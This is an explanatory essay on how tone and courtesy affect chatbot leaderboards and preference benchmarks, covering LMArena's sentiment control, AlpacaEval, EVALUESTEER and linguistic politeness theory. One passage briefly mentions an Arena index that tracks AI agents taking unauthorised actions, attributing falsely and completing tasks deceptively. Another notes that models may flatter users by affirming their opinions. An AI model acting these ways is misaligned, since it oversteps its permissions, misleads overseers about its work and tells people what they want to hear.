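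The post also reports that very positive replies won 78% of the time against negative ones and 64% against neutral ones, but very negative replies also beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. Arena suggests that very negative replies win because of requests like "Roast me", where users reward a chatbot that plays along. If so, the users asked for the hostile wording, and when the researchers subtract it as style, they also subtract some success at following instructions. Blunt corrections, like the one about Egypt, may also help explain these wins.

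These raw win rates also reflect any other differences between models that tend to write cheerfully and models that don't. The coefficients suggest a much smaller role for tone. The length coefficient was 0.2381, about eight times the coefficient for very positive tone. Part of that gap may come from scaling. Statisticians usually normalise such coefficients by how much each feature varies, which makes the coefficient for a rare tone small even if the tone has a large effect when it occurs. The table also shows that the advantage of very positive replies shrinks by about a third when the regression includes length and formatting, so enthusiastic replies seem to win partly because they are longer and more heavily formatted.

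The coefficients were small but still changed the ranking. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose noticeably.

### What Arena corrects for now

The April 2025 post promised sentiment control for every category of the leaderboard "soon". Arena's later publications don't show that this happened. When LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations with their votes that July, the data it supplied for style control consisted of token and formatting counts. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers July 2025 to late October 2026, has no entry about sentiment. Arena's *FAQ* still mentions style control as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. Based on the public record, Arena corrects for length and formatting but not for tone.

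The changelog does record other corrections. In May 2026, Arena added a term for a bias in some votes toward the reply on the left of the screen, and another for an advantage models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. The first correction is easy to justify, because a reply is no better for being on the left and subtracting the effect makes the ranking fairer.

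Arena also found that style works differently when models search the web. In August 2025 it made the plain Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search while it studied this.

Since July 2026, Arena has offered a different remedy for the problem that motivated style control. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes that problem as the risk that people will pick a reply full of false information because of its presentation, such as its formatting, length or tone. For a sample of votes, the new method uses software to extract the claims in each reply that can be checked on the web, and AI search agents to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The reply with the higher average probability wins a separate factual contest. Users can switch to a ranking that gives these contests a 25% weight alongside human votes.

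In the post announcing the method, Arena writes that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because communicating well is essential in a chat. After checking more than two million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much people like a model and how factual it is. So the worry about presentation was reasonable, but a publisher who can penalise falsehoods directly has less reason to penalise how a model presents its claims.

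Arena's newest safety measure, the Alignment Index of October 2026, also leaves out tone. It tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion by AI agents, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. A contemptuous tone affects a model's standing on Arena only if fewer people vote for the model because of it.

### Is courtesy a confounder or a mediator?

Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more lessons. Age is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect. If we compare children of the same age, the association disappears, which shows that foot size doesn't affect reading.

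A mediator is a factor through which a cause produces its effect. For example, a vaccine may prevent illness by raising the level of antibodies in the blood. If we compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people with the same antibody level, the vaccine could look useless even though it had worked. The arithmetic of the adjustment is the same in both cases, so we need to know what causes what to tell that it removed an error in one case and a real benefit in the other.

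Li and colleagues describe features such as length as confounders, but add that the definition "is to some extent up to our interpretation". When comparing models, though, the causal order is fairly clear. Training shapes a model's tone, the tone shows in its replies, and people vote on the replies. The tone of a reply can't influence which model Arena picked to write it, and both models receive the same request. Tone is therefore a mediator between the model and the vote.

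Confounding is a problem when we estimate how much tone itself affects votes. A well-trained model may be both more polite and more accurate, in which case wins due to accuracy get attributed to politeness. The riddle about Sally shows the same problem in a single reply. This is a good reason to distrust the size of a tone coefficient, but not a reason to treat tone as an error and remove it.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) more accurately call features such as length "undesirable mediators" in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The researchers distinguish the model's direct effect on the judge, which they take to be quality, from its indirect effect through length. They fit a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty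 of the instruction. Then they set the length term to zero and calculate how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

Correcting for length had strong support. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. With the correction, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking of models also agreed more closely with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94. Because that comparison used human votes as the standard, it supports correcting an AI judge that favors length more than people do, but gives no reason to correct people's own preferences.

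Dubois and colleagues rely on their own judgment, not the data, when they call a mediator "undesirable." Accuracy is a mediator too, since a better model wins votes partly by getting more answers right. Someone could add a term for correct claims and rank models on everything except correctness, but nobody would want that ranking as a measure of quality. Whether to keep tone in the ranking, like accuracy, or remove it, like position on the screen, depends on whether courtesy is part of what makes a reply good.

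Even controlling for a technical feature such as loading time can raise this difficulty. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. The report names tone as another element of style that can sway users, but the regression has no term for it. Users preferred slower replies, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh, although all the controls together moved it only to third. Scale AI also found that such reasoning helps on difficult requests. If reasoning takes time and improves the answer, adjusting for time can remove some of the credit for that improvement.

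### Two equally accurate models

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two equally accurate models to answer patients' questions. A patient asks whether she can eat before her blood test. One model replies, "Nothing but water after midnight, please. Thanks for checking." The other replies, "Nothing but water after midnight, as you'd know if you had read the leaflet." The models differ in this way whatever the question.

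Let the tone term be 1 when the first reply is courteous and the second is dismissive, and let its coefficient be 0.8. The models are equal in everything else, so their controlled strengths are equal. The courteous model's chance of winning a vote is

1 / (1 + exp(−(0 + 0.8))) ≈ 0.69

The model that doesn't scold patients wins about 690 of every 1,000 votes. An ordinary ranking puts it ahead by 0.8 in log-odds, or about 139 Elo points, while a ranking that controls for tone shows a tie. A hospital manager who saw only the controlled ranking would conclude that patients have no reason to prefer either model, even though most of them prefer the one that doesn't scold them.

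The coefficient of 0.8 is invented for the example and is far larger than the normalised coefficients LMArena published, but the resulting share of votes is realistic. On LMArena, positive replies beat negative ones 71% of the time, although differences in accuracy and length contributed to that figure.

Votes between these two models alone cannot establish the coefficient for courtesy. One model is always courteous and the other always dismissive, so courtesy and strength would explain the votes equally well, as with the value and the feature in the Deep Value Benchmark's examples. The coefficient has to be estimated from other models whose tone varies from reply to reply. The regression then assumes that courtesy affects votes equally in every conversation, whether the user is a patient worried about a blood test or a programmer who wants a line of code.

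If the scolding is a way of treating patients badly, the model that scolds is worse for the hospital's purpose, and controlling for tone removes a real difference in merit from the ranking. If patients just like "please" and "thanks" as they might like a particular typeface, the control removes something closer to decoration. The votes alone can't show which kind of difference was removed, because they look the same in both cases.

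### Why publish a controlled ranking at all?

A controlled ranking can still be useful because some people need to know which model would rank higher if both had the same tone. A developer who plans to give a model detailed instructions about how to address patients may not care about its default tone. For that developer, the more accurate model is the better purchase even if it is curt, as long as an instruction can make it polite. Dubois and colleagues make a similar argument about length. They argue that users generally expect a benchmark to evaluate the model, so they don't want its score to change much when a one-line instruction tells the model to write more.

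Removing tone from a ranking also gives some protection against developers who make their models friendlier because it is cheaper than making them better. Voters often can't check the facts in a reply, so a cheerful tone may win them over even when the facts are wrong. Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate.

Both arguments support publishing the tone-controlled ranking next to the ordinary one, but neither supports treating it as the true measure of quality. Arena already publishes both kinds of ranking for length and formatting. Its released historical data include rankings for text, vision, search and documents with and without style control. If a model falls ten places under tone control, readers learn that its tone wins it votes and can decide whether that tone is a merit.

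The description attached to each ranking matters because most readers will never look at the regression. LMArena presented sentiment control as a way to isolate a model's "intrinsic quality from stylistic embellishments". For the hospital's two models, that description would imply that their intrinsic quality is equal and that not insulting patients is an embellishment. A more accurate description would be "expected results at equal tone".

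A publisher could also adjust for tone selectively. Because the regression gives each feature its own coefficient, the publisher could calculate how models would do with equal numbers of emojis and equal enthusiasm while keeping the penalty for dismissiveness. This would require finer labels, because the classifier can currently group a reply that is "mildly critical" of a user's mistaken assumption with one that is slightly contemptuous of the user.

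### Warmth in a user's profile

Leaderboards combine the votes of many people. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether reward models, and general-purpose language models acting as judges, can use a description of one user to pick the reply that user would prefer. Each imaginary user has a set of values and a set of style preferences, which the researchers treat as "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other.

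The values come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. They vary along two dimensions, from traditional to secular-rational and from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. The style preferences cover length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, with two options for each. The researchers combined 18 sets of values with all 16 possible sets of style preferences to make 288 users.

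For each of 24 questions, such as whether family is important, GPT-4o wrote two replies that leaned toward opposite answers and then rewrote them in different styles. The two replies in a pair take either different stances or the same stance in different styles. The benchmark has six pairs for each combination of user, question and style, for a total of 165,888 comparisons.

When a model received a full user profile, with about 200 statements about the user's values and four about their style preferences, it picked the right reply less than 75% of the time at best. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly under those conditions. The gap still shows that models have trouble finding the relevant statements in a long profile. Accuracy was about three points lower for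 warmth than for the other styles.

The researchers then tested conflicts, where one reply matches the user's values in a style the user dislikes, and the other matches the user's preferred style but takes a stance that fits their values less well. They did not tell the models which to prioritise. The six models favoured style over values by an average of 32.83 percentage points, or roughly two choices to one, and by 46.6 points at most. The models still favoured style when the researchers cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style, so that values no longer took up most of the text.

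Ghate and colleagues call this a "style-over-substance" bias and connect it with earlier findings about AI judges. For example, in *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) report that AI judges prioritize style over factuality and safety, and that their preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. "Bias" is a fair word for this because a judge that prefers a well-presented falsehood to a plain truth is mistaken, whatever the user's taste in presentation.

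In EVALUESTEER, however, the substance is a stance on a contested question. For example, a religious user who likes warm replies might ask about the importance of God. One reply coldly affirms the user's faith, and the other warmly offers a more secular view. The benchmark counts the first as correct. But plenty of religious people would rather talk to a kind sceptic than to a cold fellow believer, and might well give a moral reason for it. A model that picks the warm reply has made a reasonable guess about such a person. The opposite policy even carries some danger, because a model that always puts a user's "values" first in this sense will tend to tell people that their opinions are right.

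The headline margin of 32.83 points also pools all four styles, so it does not show how models treat short replies and warm ones separately. This matters because a preference for short replies is less likely to be a value than a preference for warm ones. When describing which styles the models prefer without a profile, the researchers also label the opposite of warm "cold / formal", which merges tone with formality.

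The researchers chose to make values and style independent in the profiles. Pairing every set of values with every set of style preferences lets them tell which of the two a model is following, but the profiles cannot represent a user who wants warmth because of what they value. If Mrs Rao believes that people should be gentle with anyone who is ill, her profile can record her liking for warm replies under style and her views on religion, authority and national pride under values, but not that her belief about gentleness is why she likes warm replies. If her recorded values and style preferences conflicted, the benchmark would still count a model as biased for favouring the warm reply.

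## How politeness theory explains respect, distance and closeness in wording

EVALUESTEER treats warmth as separate from a user's values. Whether that is right depends partly on what warm or formal wording conveys to the recipient. Linguists and psychologists have studied this for decades, and one of their most influential early studies was about pronouns.

### Power and solidarity

Speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish have two words for "you" when they talk to one person. Brown and Gilman (1960), in *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity*, called the familiar word T and the polite word V, after the Latin *tu* and *vos*. They argued that the choice depends on the power and solidarity between the two people. Power is one person's ability to control the other's behaviour. Solidarity is the closeness that comes from being alike in ways that matter, such as having the same family, profession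 or politics.

Two people can't both have power over each other in the same matter, so when pronouns mark power, each person uses a different one. In medieval Europe a master said T to his servant and the servant replied with V. Solidarity is mutual, so friends exchange T, and equals who are not close exchange V. A speaker who says T therefore treats the listener as an inferior if he expects V in return, but as a friend if he welcomes T.

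English speakers no longer use "thou" in ordinary conversation, but they do something similar with names. If Mrs Rao's doctor calls her "Anita" and expects to be called "Dr Evans", they are following the pattern of master and servant. If he is happy to be "Tom", they are following that of friends. The psychiatric patients who noticed that staff kept titles for themselves were objecting to the master-and-servant pattern. Brown and Gilman give a harsher example from the American South of their time, where white people called Black people by their first names and expected a title back. Someone who reads only "Hey Anita, Tuesday's off" can't tell which pattern the sender has in mind.

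Power and solidarity sometimes favor different pronouns. A customer might use the familiar T to a waiter because the customer has more power, or the polite V because they are strangers. According to Brown and Gilman, power decided such cases well into the nineteenth century, and solidarity has mostly decided them since. Their best evidence was a questionnaire that 50 French, 20 German and 11 Italian men answered while studying in Boston. For six relationships where the two principles conflict, only 11% of the French answers, 12% of the German and 27% of the Italian followed the old unequal pattern.

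These were young men from professional families, so their answers don't show how farmers or servants spoke. They still recognised the older meaning of T. Most of the French students thought saying T to a waiter would be in shockingly bad taste, apparently because it would claim a superiority they felt obliged to disown.

Some groups have also treated the choice of pronoun as a claim about equality. George Fox, who founded the Quakers in seventeenth-century England, said "thee" and "thou" to everyone, rich or poor. Thomas Ellwood, a convert, recalled that his father hit him with his fists for doing the same at home. During the French Revolution, the Committee of Public Safety condemned "vous" as a relic of feudalism and ordered everyone to use "tu".

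Brown and Gilman sorted the 50 French students into seven groups by how widely they used T, then compared the groups' average scores on a survey of attitudes to religion, economics, race and sex. The groups that used T more widely tended to be more radical, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A correlation between group averages is usually much stronger than the correlation among individuals, and Brown and Gilman allowed that left-leaning students might have been following a fashion. Still, in this sample a preference about address was related to political and moral attitudes, whereas EVALUESTEER assumes in its profiles that style preferences and values are independent.

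### Face and the weight of an act

The most influential theory of politeness comes from *Politeness* (1987), by Penelope Brown (not the Roger Brown of the pronoun study) and Stephen Levinson. They compared English with Tamil, from south India, and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and found strikingly similar ways of being polite in all three. Their definition of politeness includes friendliness as well as formality.

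Brown and Levinson explained the similarities with the idea of face, which they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Face is the public self-image that a person claims. Positive face is the wish to be approved of, and negative face is the wish not to be imposed on. Ordinary conversation puts both at risk. Criticism threatens the listener's positive face, and a request threatens their negative face because it pressures them to do something. Brown and Levinson called such moves face-threatening acts.

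The table lists several ways a speaker can carry out a face-threatening act, from most to least threatening. The examples come from eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, teaching material in which someone at a bus stop has no money for the fare.

| Strategy | How it works | At the bus stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bald | Ask outright, with no softening | "Give me some money!" |
| Positive politeness | Ask openly, but treat the listener as a friend | "Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow." |
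| Negative politeness | Ask openly, but apologise, hedge or leave a way out | "I'm sorry to trouble you, but could I possibly borrow some money?" |
| Off record | Hint, so that the speaker can deny having asked | "Oh no, I'm out of cash" |
| Avoidance | Don't ask | Walk home |

Positive politeness ranks as riskier than negative politeness because it presumes closeness. Asking for money with "Be a pal" works if the listener is willing to be treated as a friend. If not, the speaker has made an unwelcome claim of friendship in addition to the request.

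The choice of strategy depends on how serious the threat is. Brown and Levinson called this its weight, W, and calculated it by simple addition:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act is considered in their culture. As Dimitrova-Galaczi explains in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, the theory predicts that speakers will choose more polite strategies as the sum of D, P and R rises.

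The clinic's message threatens Mrs Rao's negative face, because she has to rearrange her week, and perhaps her positive face too, if she takes it to mean that her health is a low priority. Suppose we score each factor from 0 to 5. The numbers are invented, but they show how the formula works:

| Who receives the message | D | P | R | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mrs Rao, a stranger, about a routine check-up | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
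| A friend of the receptionist, about a routine check-up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The same friend, after waiting four months | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

With a weight of 4, the receptionist might write "Hi Anita, sorry, Tuesday's off". With a weight of 7, we would expect more care, such as the title and apology in the clinic's formal message.

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. The friend who has waited four months gets the same total as the stranger, and the receptionist will want to apologise to both. But calling the friend "Mrs Rao" would be odd and might hurt her. Distance calls for a title and a large imposition calls for an apology, but once we add the two together, we can't tell which is needed.

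The power score is low in every row because patients have little power over a clinic. If the patient were the health minister, P might be 5, and the formula would predict a more careful letter. That prediction may well be accurate, but it is not advice about what the clinic should do, since few people think a minister is owed more courtesy than Mrs Rao when their appointments are cancelled.

Patients have to infer the sender's scores from the wording. "Hey Anita, Tuesday's off" suits an act of very little weight, but Mrs Rao knows that the sender is a stranger and that the appointment matters to her. She might conclude that the sender is trying to be friendly, which means treating D as low. She might instead conclude that the sender thinks she has no standing (a low P) or that cancelling on her is a small thing (a low R). All of these readings fit the message, so two patients can read the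 same words and form opposite views of how the clinic regards them.

### Formal insults and casual honours

In the clinic examples, the more formal message is also the more polite one, but formal wording is not always polite. In Christopher Marlowe's play *Tamburlaine*, the conqueror keeps the Turkish emperor Bajazeth as a starving prisoner. A captor would normally call a captive "thou", but when Bajazeth asks for more meat, Tamburlaine calls him "sir" and "you" and tells him to watch his diet. Brown and Gilman point out that he uses the respectful form to mock Bajazeth for the power he has lost.

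Formal wording can also hurt without any mockery. The two friends in Shakespeare's *Two Gentlemen of Verona* call each other "thou" until they disagree about love, then switch to "you". Brown and Gilman's informants said modern speakers almost never return to V after they have begun using T with someone, because going back would mean a complete withdrawal of esteem.

Casual wording can be an honour. Several French informants said that mountaineers switch to the familiar "tu" above a certain altitude, where their lives depend on each other. American academics invite a student who has just earned a doctorate to use first names, which marks the student as a colleague. The new graduate may find this difficult, but insisting on "Professor" would mean declining to be treated as a colleague.

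In all these cases, people notice how the form they hear differs from the one they expect from that speaker. The same word can therefore convey admiration or contempt, depending on what is usual between the two people.

Mock politeness, where polite wording conveys an insult, is the hardest case for measuring tone. *The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026) defines it as impoliteness that arises from a mismatch between the words and the situation or within the words themselves. In one of its examples, a man arrives late at a barbecue restaurant and apologises. A friend replies that it is already a huge mark of respect to the restaurant for such a busy man to grace them with his presence. The friend is using deferential wording to criticise him for being late.

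Zhang and colleagues collected 100 short Chinese exchanges. About 60 came from sources such as television dramas and interviews, and about 40 were simulated, including some written by language models. They asked six models to label each exchange as polite, impolite or mock polite. With only basic instructions, the models got between 72% and 86% right. Definitions that mentioned the mismatch between polite wording and impolite intent helped some of them, and ByteDance's Doubao reached 91%. GPT-5.1 dropped from 81% to 78% with definitions, and to 70% when given one example of each category instead.

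The researchers examined the errors of one model, Kimi, more closely. Without definitions, it confused mock politeness with real politeness in 8–10% of cases. This figure seems to be a share of all 100 exchanges, so if about a third of them were mock polite, Kimi misjudged roughly a quarter or more of the mock polite ones. The test is small, and stronger models have appeared since, so it is poor evidence about how well current models detect sarcasm.

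The restaurant example shows why context matters for measuring tone. LMArena's classifier used only the chatbot's wording. Without the information that the man was late, it would probably label the friend's remark as very positive.

### A speaker with several goals

Brown and Levinson describe why a speaker might soften a remark, but their theory makes few precise predictions about which remark the speaker will choose. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a mathematical model that does. Their speaker has heard a friend's poem and must give an opinion. The true quality of the poem is between zero and three hearts, and the speaker can use "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", with or without "not". The value, or utility, of each possible remark *w* is

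U(w) = ω₁ × (information) + ω₂ × (kindness) + ω₃ × (self-presentation) − cost

The weights ω represent how much the speaker cares about each goal. Information is the logarithm of the probability the friend assigns to the true rating after hearing the remark. Kindness is the number of hearts the friend will expect the poem to have earned. Self-presentation measures how well the remark leads the friend to see the speaker as having the intended mix of honesty and kindness. The cost rises with the number of words. The speaker usually picks the remark with the highest total, but sometimes one that comes close.

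Suppose the poem deserves zero hearts and the speaker wants to appear both honest and kind. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the calculation, with all three weights set to 1 and the cost left out:

| Remark | Information | Kindness | Total of these two | Self-presentation | Total of all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It was terrible" | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
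| "It was amazing" | −3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | −1.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

If the speaker wants only to inform and be kind, the blunt truth is the best choice here and the vague "It wasn't terrible" is the worst. Once the speaker also cares about how they come across, the vague remark becomes the best choice by a wide margin. It tells the friend little about the poem, but it suggests that the speaker was trying to be truthful without being cruel. Yoon and colleagues found that their full model predicted people's choices with high accuracy and did better than versions with fewer goals.

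The model measures kindness only by how good the friend believes the poem to be, so the kindest remark is always the most flattering one. It has no separate term for treating someone with respect. In the clinic example, both messages convey the same bad news, so the model would score them about the same on information and kindness. Apart from the model's penalty for extra words, any difference between "Mrs Rao, I am sorry to tell you" and "Hey Anita" would have to come from self-presentation, meaning what the patient infers about the sender's aims. Self-presentation can reasonably account for some of what tone conveys, but it leaves out what the patient infers about her own standing.

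Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave the same kind of task to language models. When the models had to choose from the eight fixed remarks, the larger ones chose much like people. GPT-4o's choices correlated with human choices at 0.75, while a small Llama model's correlated at only 0.11. But the models sometimes softened bad news even when told only to be informative.

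The researchers then let 156 people and three models write their own feedback. Another 156 people compared the results and preferred the models' version in 66% of trials. Negations such as "wasn't terrible", which Yoon and colleagues studied, were one device among many. They appeared in only 35 of the 527 responses that rated the work with a simple adjective.

Zhao and Hawkins also labelled each response with Brown and Levinson's strategies. As the work got better, people used more compliments and expressions of interest (positive politeness) and less hedging and indirectness (negative politeness). The models also complimented better work more, but they kept hedging more than people did. Zhao and Hawkins worry that people will take hedged praise as criticism. The clinic might make this sort of mistake by writing to the receptionist's friend as if she were a stranger.

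The responses evaluators preferred did not differ significantly from the ones they rejected in their mix of strategies, so the 66% figure doesn't show that people like hedging. The researchers could not find out what drove the choices, but they guess that evaluators may have ignored the stated goal and picked whichever response sounded nicer. That would matter for preference data, since the same people might react differently to feedback on their own work.

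### Respect in police officers' speech

Politeness theory would have little practical value if people couldn't agree on which wording is respectful. The best-known evidence that they can comes from traffic stops. Voigt and colleagues (2017), in *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, studied transcripts of 981 stops by 245 officers in Oakland, California, during one month in 2014.

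The researchers first asked 70 people to rate 414 of the officers' remarks for how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial they were. At least ten people rated each remark. The researchers showed them only the text of the officer's words and what the driver had said just before, and did not tell them the driver's race. The raters largely agreed with each other. Two underlying dimensions, which the researchers called respect and formality, accounted for most of the variation in the five ratings. Officers' remarks to white drivers scored higher for respect than their remarks to Black drivers, but did not differ significantly in formality.

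The researchers then built a statistical model to predict the ratings from features of the wording, many of them from politeness theory. Apologies, thanks, "sir" or "ma'am", and remarks such as "drive safe" raised the respect score. Calling a driver by first name or "man" lowered it, as did telling the driver to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers used the model to score all 36,738 remarks. White drivers were 57% more likely than Black drivers to hear a remark in the top tenth for respect, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one in the bottom tenth. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence, and the location and outcome of the stop.

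The study shows that strangers who can't hear a speaker's voice still largely agree about how much respect the words convey. It also supports keeping respect separate from formality, because a benchmark that recorded only how formal the officers were would have missed the disparity. The study can't show what the officers intended or how the drivers felt.

### Japanese and the role of choice

Linguists who work on Japanese made the criticism of Brown and Levinson that bears most directly on "neutral" wording. Dimitrova-Galaczi describes Yoshiko Matsumoto's example, "Today is Saturday". The sentence asks for nothing and criticises no one, so it is hard to see whose face it could threaten. Yet a Japanese speaker has to end it with a form such as *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, and each implies a different relationship with the listener, so every version of the sentence conveys some relationship.

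Sachiko Ide and her colleagues argued that Japanese speakers choose honorific forms mainly by *wakimae* (discernment), recognising their place in relation to others and following the convention for it. On this view, Brown and Levinson's speaker, who calculates how to protect everyone's face while getting something done, is a Western individualist. Critics made a similar point about other languages. Onuigbo Nwoye, who studied Igbo, a language of Nigeria, proposed that the group's face matters as well as the individual's.

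Pizziconi has replied that Japanese honorifics follow much the same principles as English politeness, and that speakers of both languages use them strategically. But she credits the Japanese critics with showing that Brown and Levinson overstated the role of negative politeness. Other researchers describe the contrast between the languages as one of degree. According to Dimitrova-Galaczi, Gabriele Kasper argued that every language has forms that mark social relationships, and that languages differ in how obligatory those forms are.

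The difference seems to be a matter of degree, because English speakers also often follow convention. If the clinic's software prints "Mrs" on every letter, Mrs Rao can infer almost nothing from the title about what the receptionist thinks of her. The title can still convey that the clinic itself treats its patients with some respect, and she would notice if hers were the only letter without it. So Ide and Matsumoto's point weakens the claim that polite wording reveals a speaker's calculations, but not the claim that it conveys something about a relationship.

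English leaves more room to avoid choosing a form of address. Brown and Gilman observe that a new graduate who isn't ready for first names can say "you" and use no name. A clinic could do the same with "Your appointment on Tuesday has been cancelled." A patient might find that wording neutral or impersonal.

### Who decides what is polite?

Haugh (2007) notes that researchers had by then challenged Brown and Levinson's dominance for twenty years. Gino Eelen and Richard Watts, among the most radical challengers, questioned whether a theorist is entitled to say which wording is polite. They relied on a distinction between first-order politeness, which is what ordinary people mean when they call something polite or rude, and second-order politeness, which is a technical concept in a theory. Eelen argued that theorists often present their own judgments as norms that a whole society shares, even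 though people argue about politeness all the time.

Watts added that people wouldn't call most considerate behaviour polite. He called behaviour "politic" if people expect it and it keeps a relationship running smoothly, and reserved "polite" for behaviour that goes further and improves the speaker's own image. A title on a clinic letter would usually be politic, and Mrs Rao might notice it only if it were missing. This could affect preference data, because annotators comparing two courteous replies may not think about a courtesy that both contain.

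In *We're Not In A Club Now*, Grainger similarly objects that Brown and Levinson tend to treat meaning as a property of the speech act itself, with little role for context. Their ranking of strategies is open to this objection because "Give me some money!" may be the rudest option at a bus stop but could be affectionate between brothers.

Dimitrova-Galaczi answers that much of the dispute comes from confusing the two levels. A theory can use a technical concept of politeness to explain patterns across languages, as long as nobody mistakes it for a report of what a particular group calls polite. The police study gives another partial answer. People argue about politeness, but the Oakland raters could not have agreed as much as they did if their judgments had nothing in common.

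Agreement among observers doesn't settle whose judgment should count when observers and participants differ. Zhang and colleagues label one exchange from a celebrity interview mock polite. The host asks the actor Bai Jingting whether he would be willing to look ugly for a film role, and he laughs and says it would be no problem. The researchers saw a concealed insult, but Bai seems to have taken the question as a joke, or at least was happy to treat it as one. Eelen and Watts would give Bai's reaction much more weight than the label.

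Sources of preference data differ in whether the raters are the people being addressed. Arena's voters judge how a chatbot has addressed them, while the Deep Value Benchmark's raters judged formal titles as observers.

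## Why the same formal wording can mean respect or coldness

Suppose two patients receive the clinic's formal message, each addressed by title and surname. One feels respected and the other feels kept at a distance. Politeness theory suggests that they guessed differently about how the sender sees the relationship, but it doesn't explain how a title came to convey anything about a relationship. Linguists explain this through indexicality, the way a linguistic form points to a social fact, such as a relationship or an identity, because the two regularly occur together, much as smoke points to fire.

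### How a form acquires its associations

In 2003 the anthropologist Michael Silverstein described these associations as developing in successive orders. At the first order, a form is simply more common in a certain group or setting. "We regret to inform you" is common in letters from banks, courts and hospitals, but hardly ever appears in texts between friends. An outsider could discover this by counting, even if nobody who used the phrase had noticed.

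At the next order, people have noticed the pattern and associate the form with qualities they see in its usual users. Someone who thinks of institutions as careful and serious will hear the phrase that way, while someone who has had bad experiences with them may find it cold, even if the two agree completely about where the phrase occurs. Once the phrase has these associations, people can also use it to sound serious in places where it was never common, which gives others a new pattern to notice and interpret.

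In a 1992 essay on gender, the linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs argued that few linguistic forms point directly to an identity. Most convey a stance, an attitude or manner the speaker adopts at that moment, which people then associate with an identity. In Japanese, for example, ending a sentence with *wa* adds gentle emphasis, while *ze* adds coarse emphasis. Listeners associate *wa* with women and *ze* with men because they expect women to be gentle and men to be coarse.

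A title such as "Mrs" can convey reserve, which may seem respectful or cold depending on who uses it. People expect reserve from a doctor they have just met, so "Mrs Rao" sounds professional from one. If Mrs Rao's sister wrote to her that way, it would suggest a quarrel.

Burnett's *Sociolinguistic Interaction and Identity Construction* describes a study in which the linguist Scott Kiesling applied Ochs's idea to an American college fraternity. He recorded how often members pronounced "-ing" as "-in'", as in "workin'". On average they did so 75% of the time when socialising and 47% of the time in meetings. A member called Mack dropped from 73% to 13%, while another, Speed, only dropped from 95% to 82%. In Kiesling's interpretation, both men wanted to sound powerful in meetings, Mack as a leader who knew what was good for the group and Speed as a hard-working rebel with no respect for rank.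 People can therefore use casual speech to claim authority as well as to relax.

These associations also have to spread. Asif Agha, another linguistic anthropologist, used the term *enregisterment* for how a way of speaking becomes publicly recognised as a register with a certain social value. His main example was Received Pronunciation, the prestigious British accent. From the eighteenth century on, pronunciation guides, etiquette books, novels and cheap magazines taught the public to recognise it as the speech of educated people, though far fewer people learned to speak it. Schools and letter-writing manuals have probably done something similar for "Dear Mrs Rao", which would explain why most patients recognise it as formal even if they would never write it themselves.

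In 2008 the linguist Penelope Eckert called the set of related meanings a form can have its *indexical field*. Context determines which of them listeners hear. Her example was Americans who pronounce the "t" in words like "water" crisply instead of using the usual quick, soft sound. Listeners may find the crisp version educated, polite, prissy or annoyed, and each of these is a plausible reason for speaking with extra care. A speaker may articulate clearly because they are educated or considerate, or because they are irritated at having to repeat themselves.

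Burnett also reports an experiment by Robert Podesva and colleagues in which 70 people listened to recordings of six American politicians with and without the crisp "t". The crisp "t" made John Edwards and Condoleezza Rice sound more articulate, but it made Nancy Pelosi sound less friendly and less sincere.

### Changing a single sound

That experiment used the matched-guise technique. Researchers prepare two recordings that differ in only one feature, play each to a different group of listeners, and ask what the speaker is like. If the reactions differ, the feature must be responsible.

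Campbell-Kibler (2007), in *Accent, (ING), and the Social Logic of Listener Perceptions*, used the technique to study "-ing" and "-in'". She interviewed eight university students, four each from North Carolina and California, and chose four excerpts of 10 to 20 seconds from each interview. She then had the speakers record both pronunciations of each relevant word and spliced them into the excerpts. This produced 32 pairs of recordings, and each pair differed only in two to six word endings. She discussed the recordings with 55 students in small groups, then ran an online experiment in which 124 other students each heard one recording of every speaker. She didn't tell the online group what she was studying.

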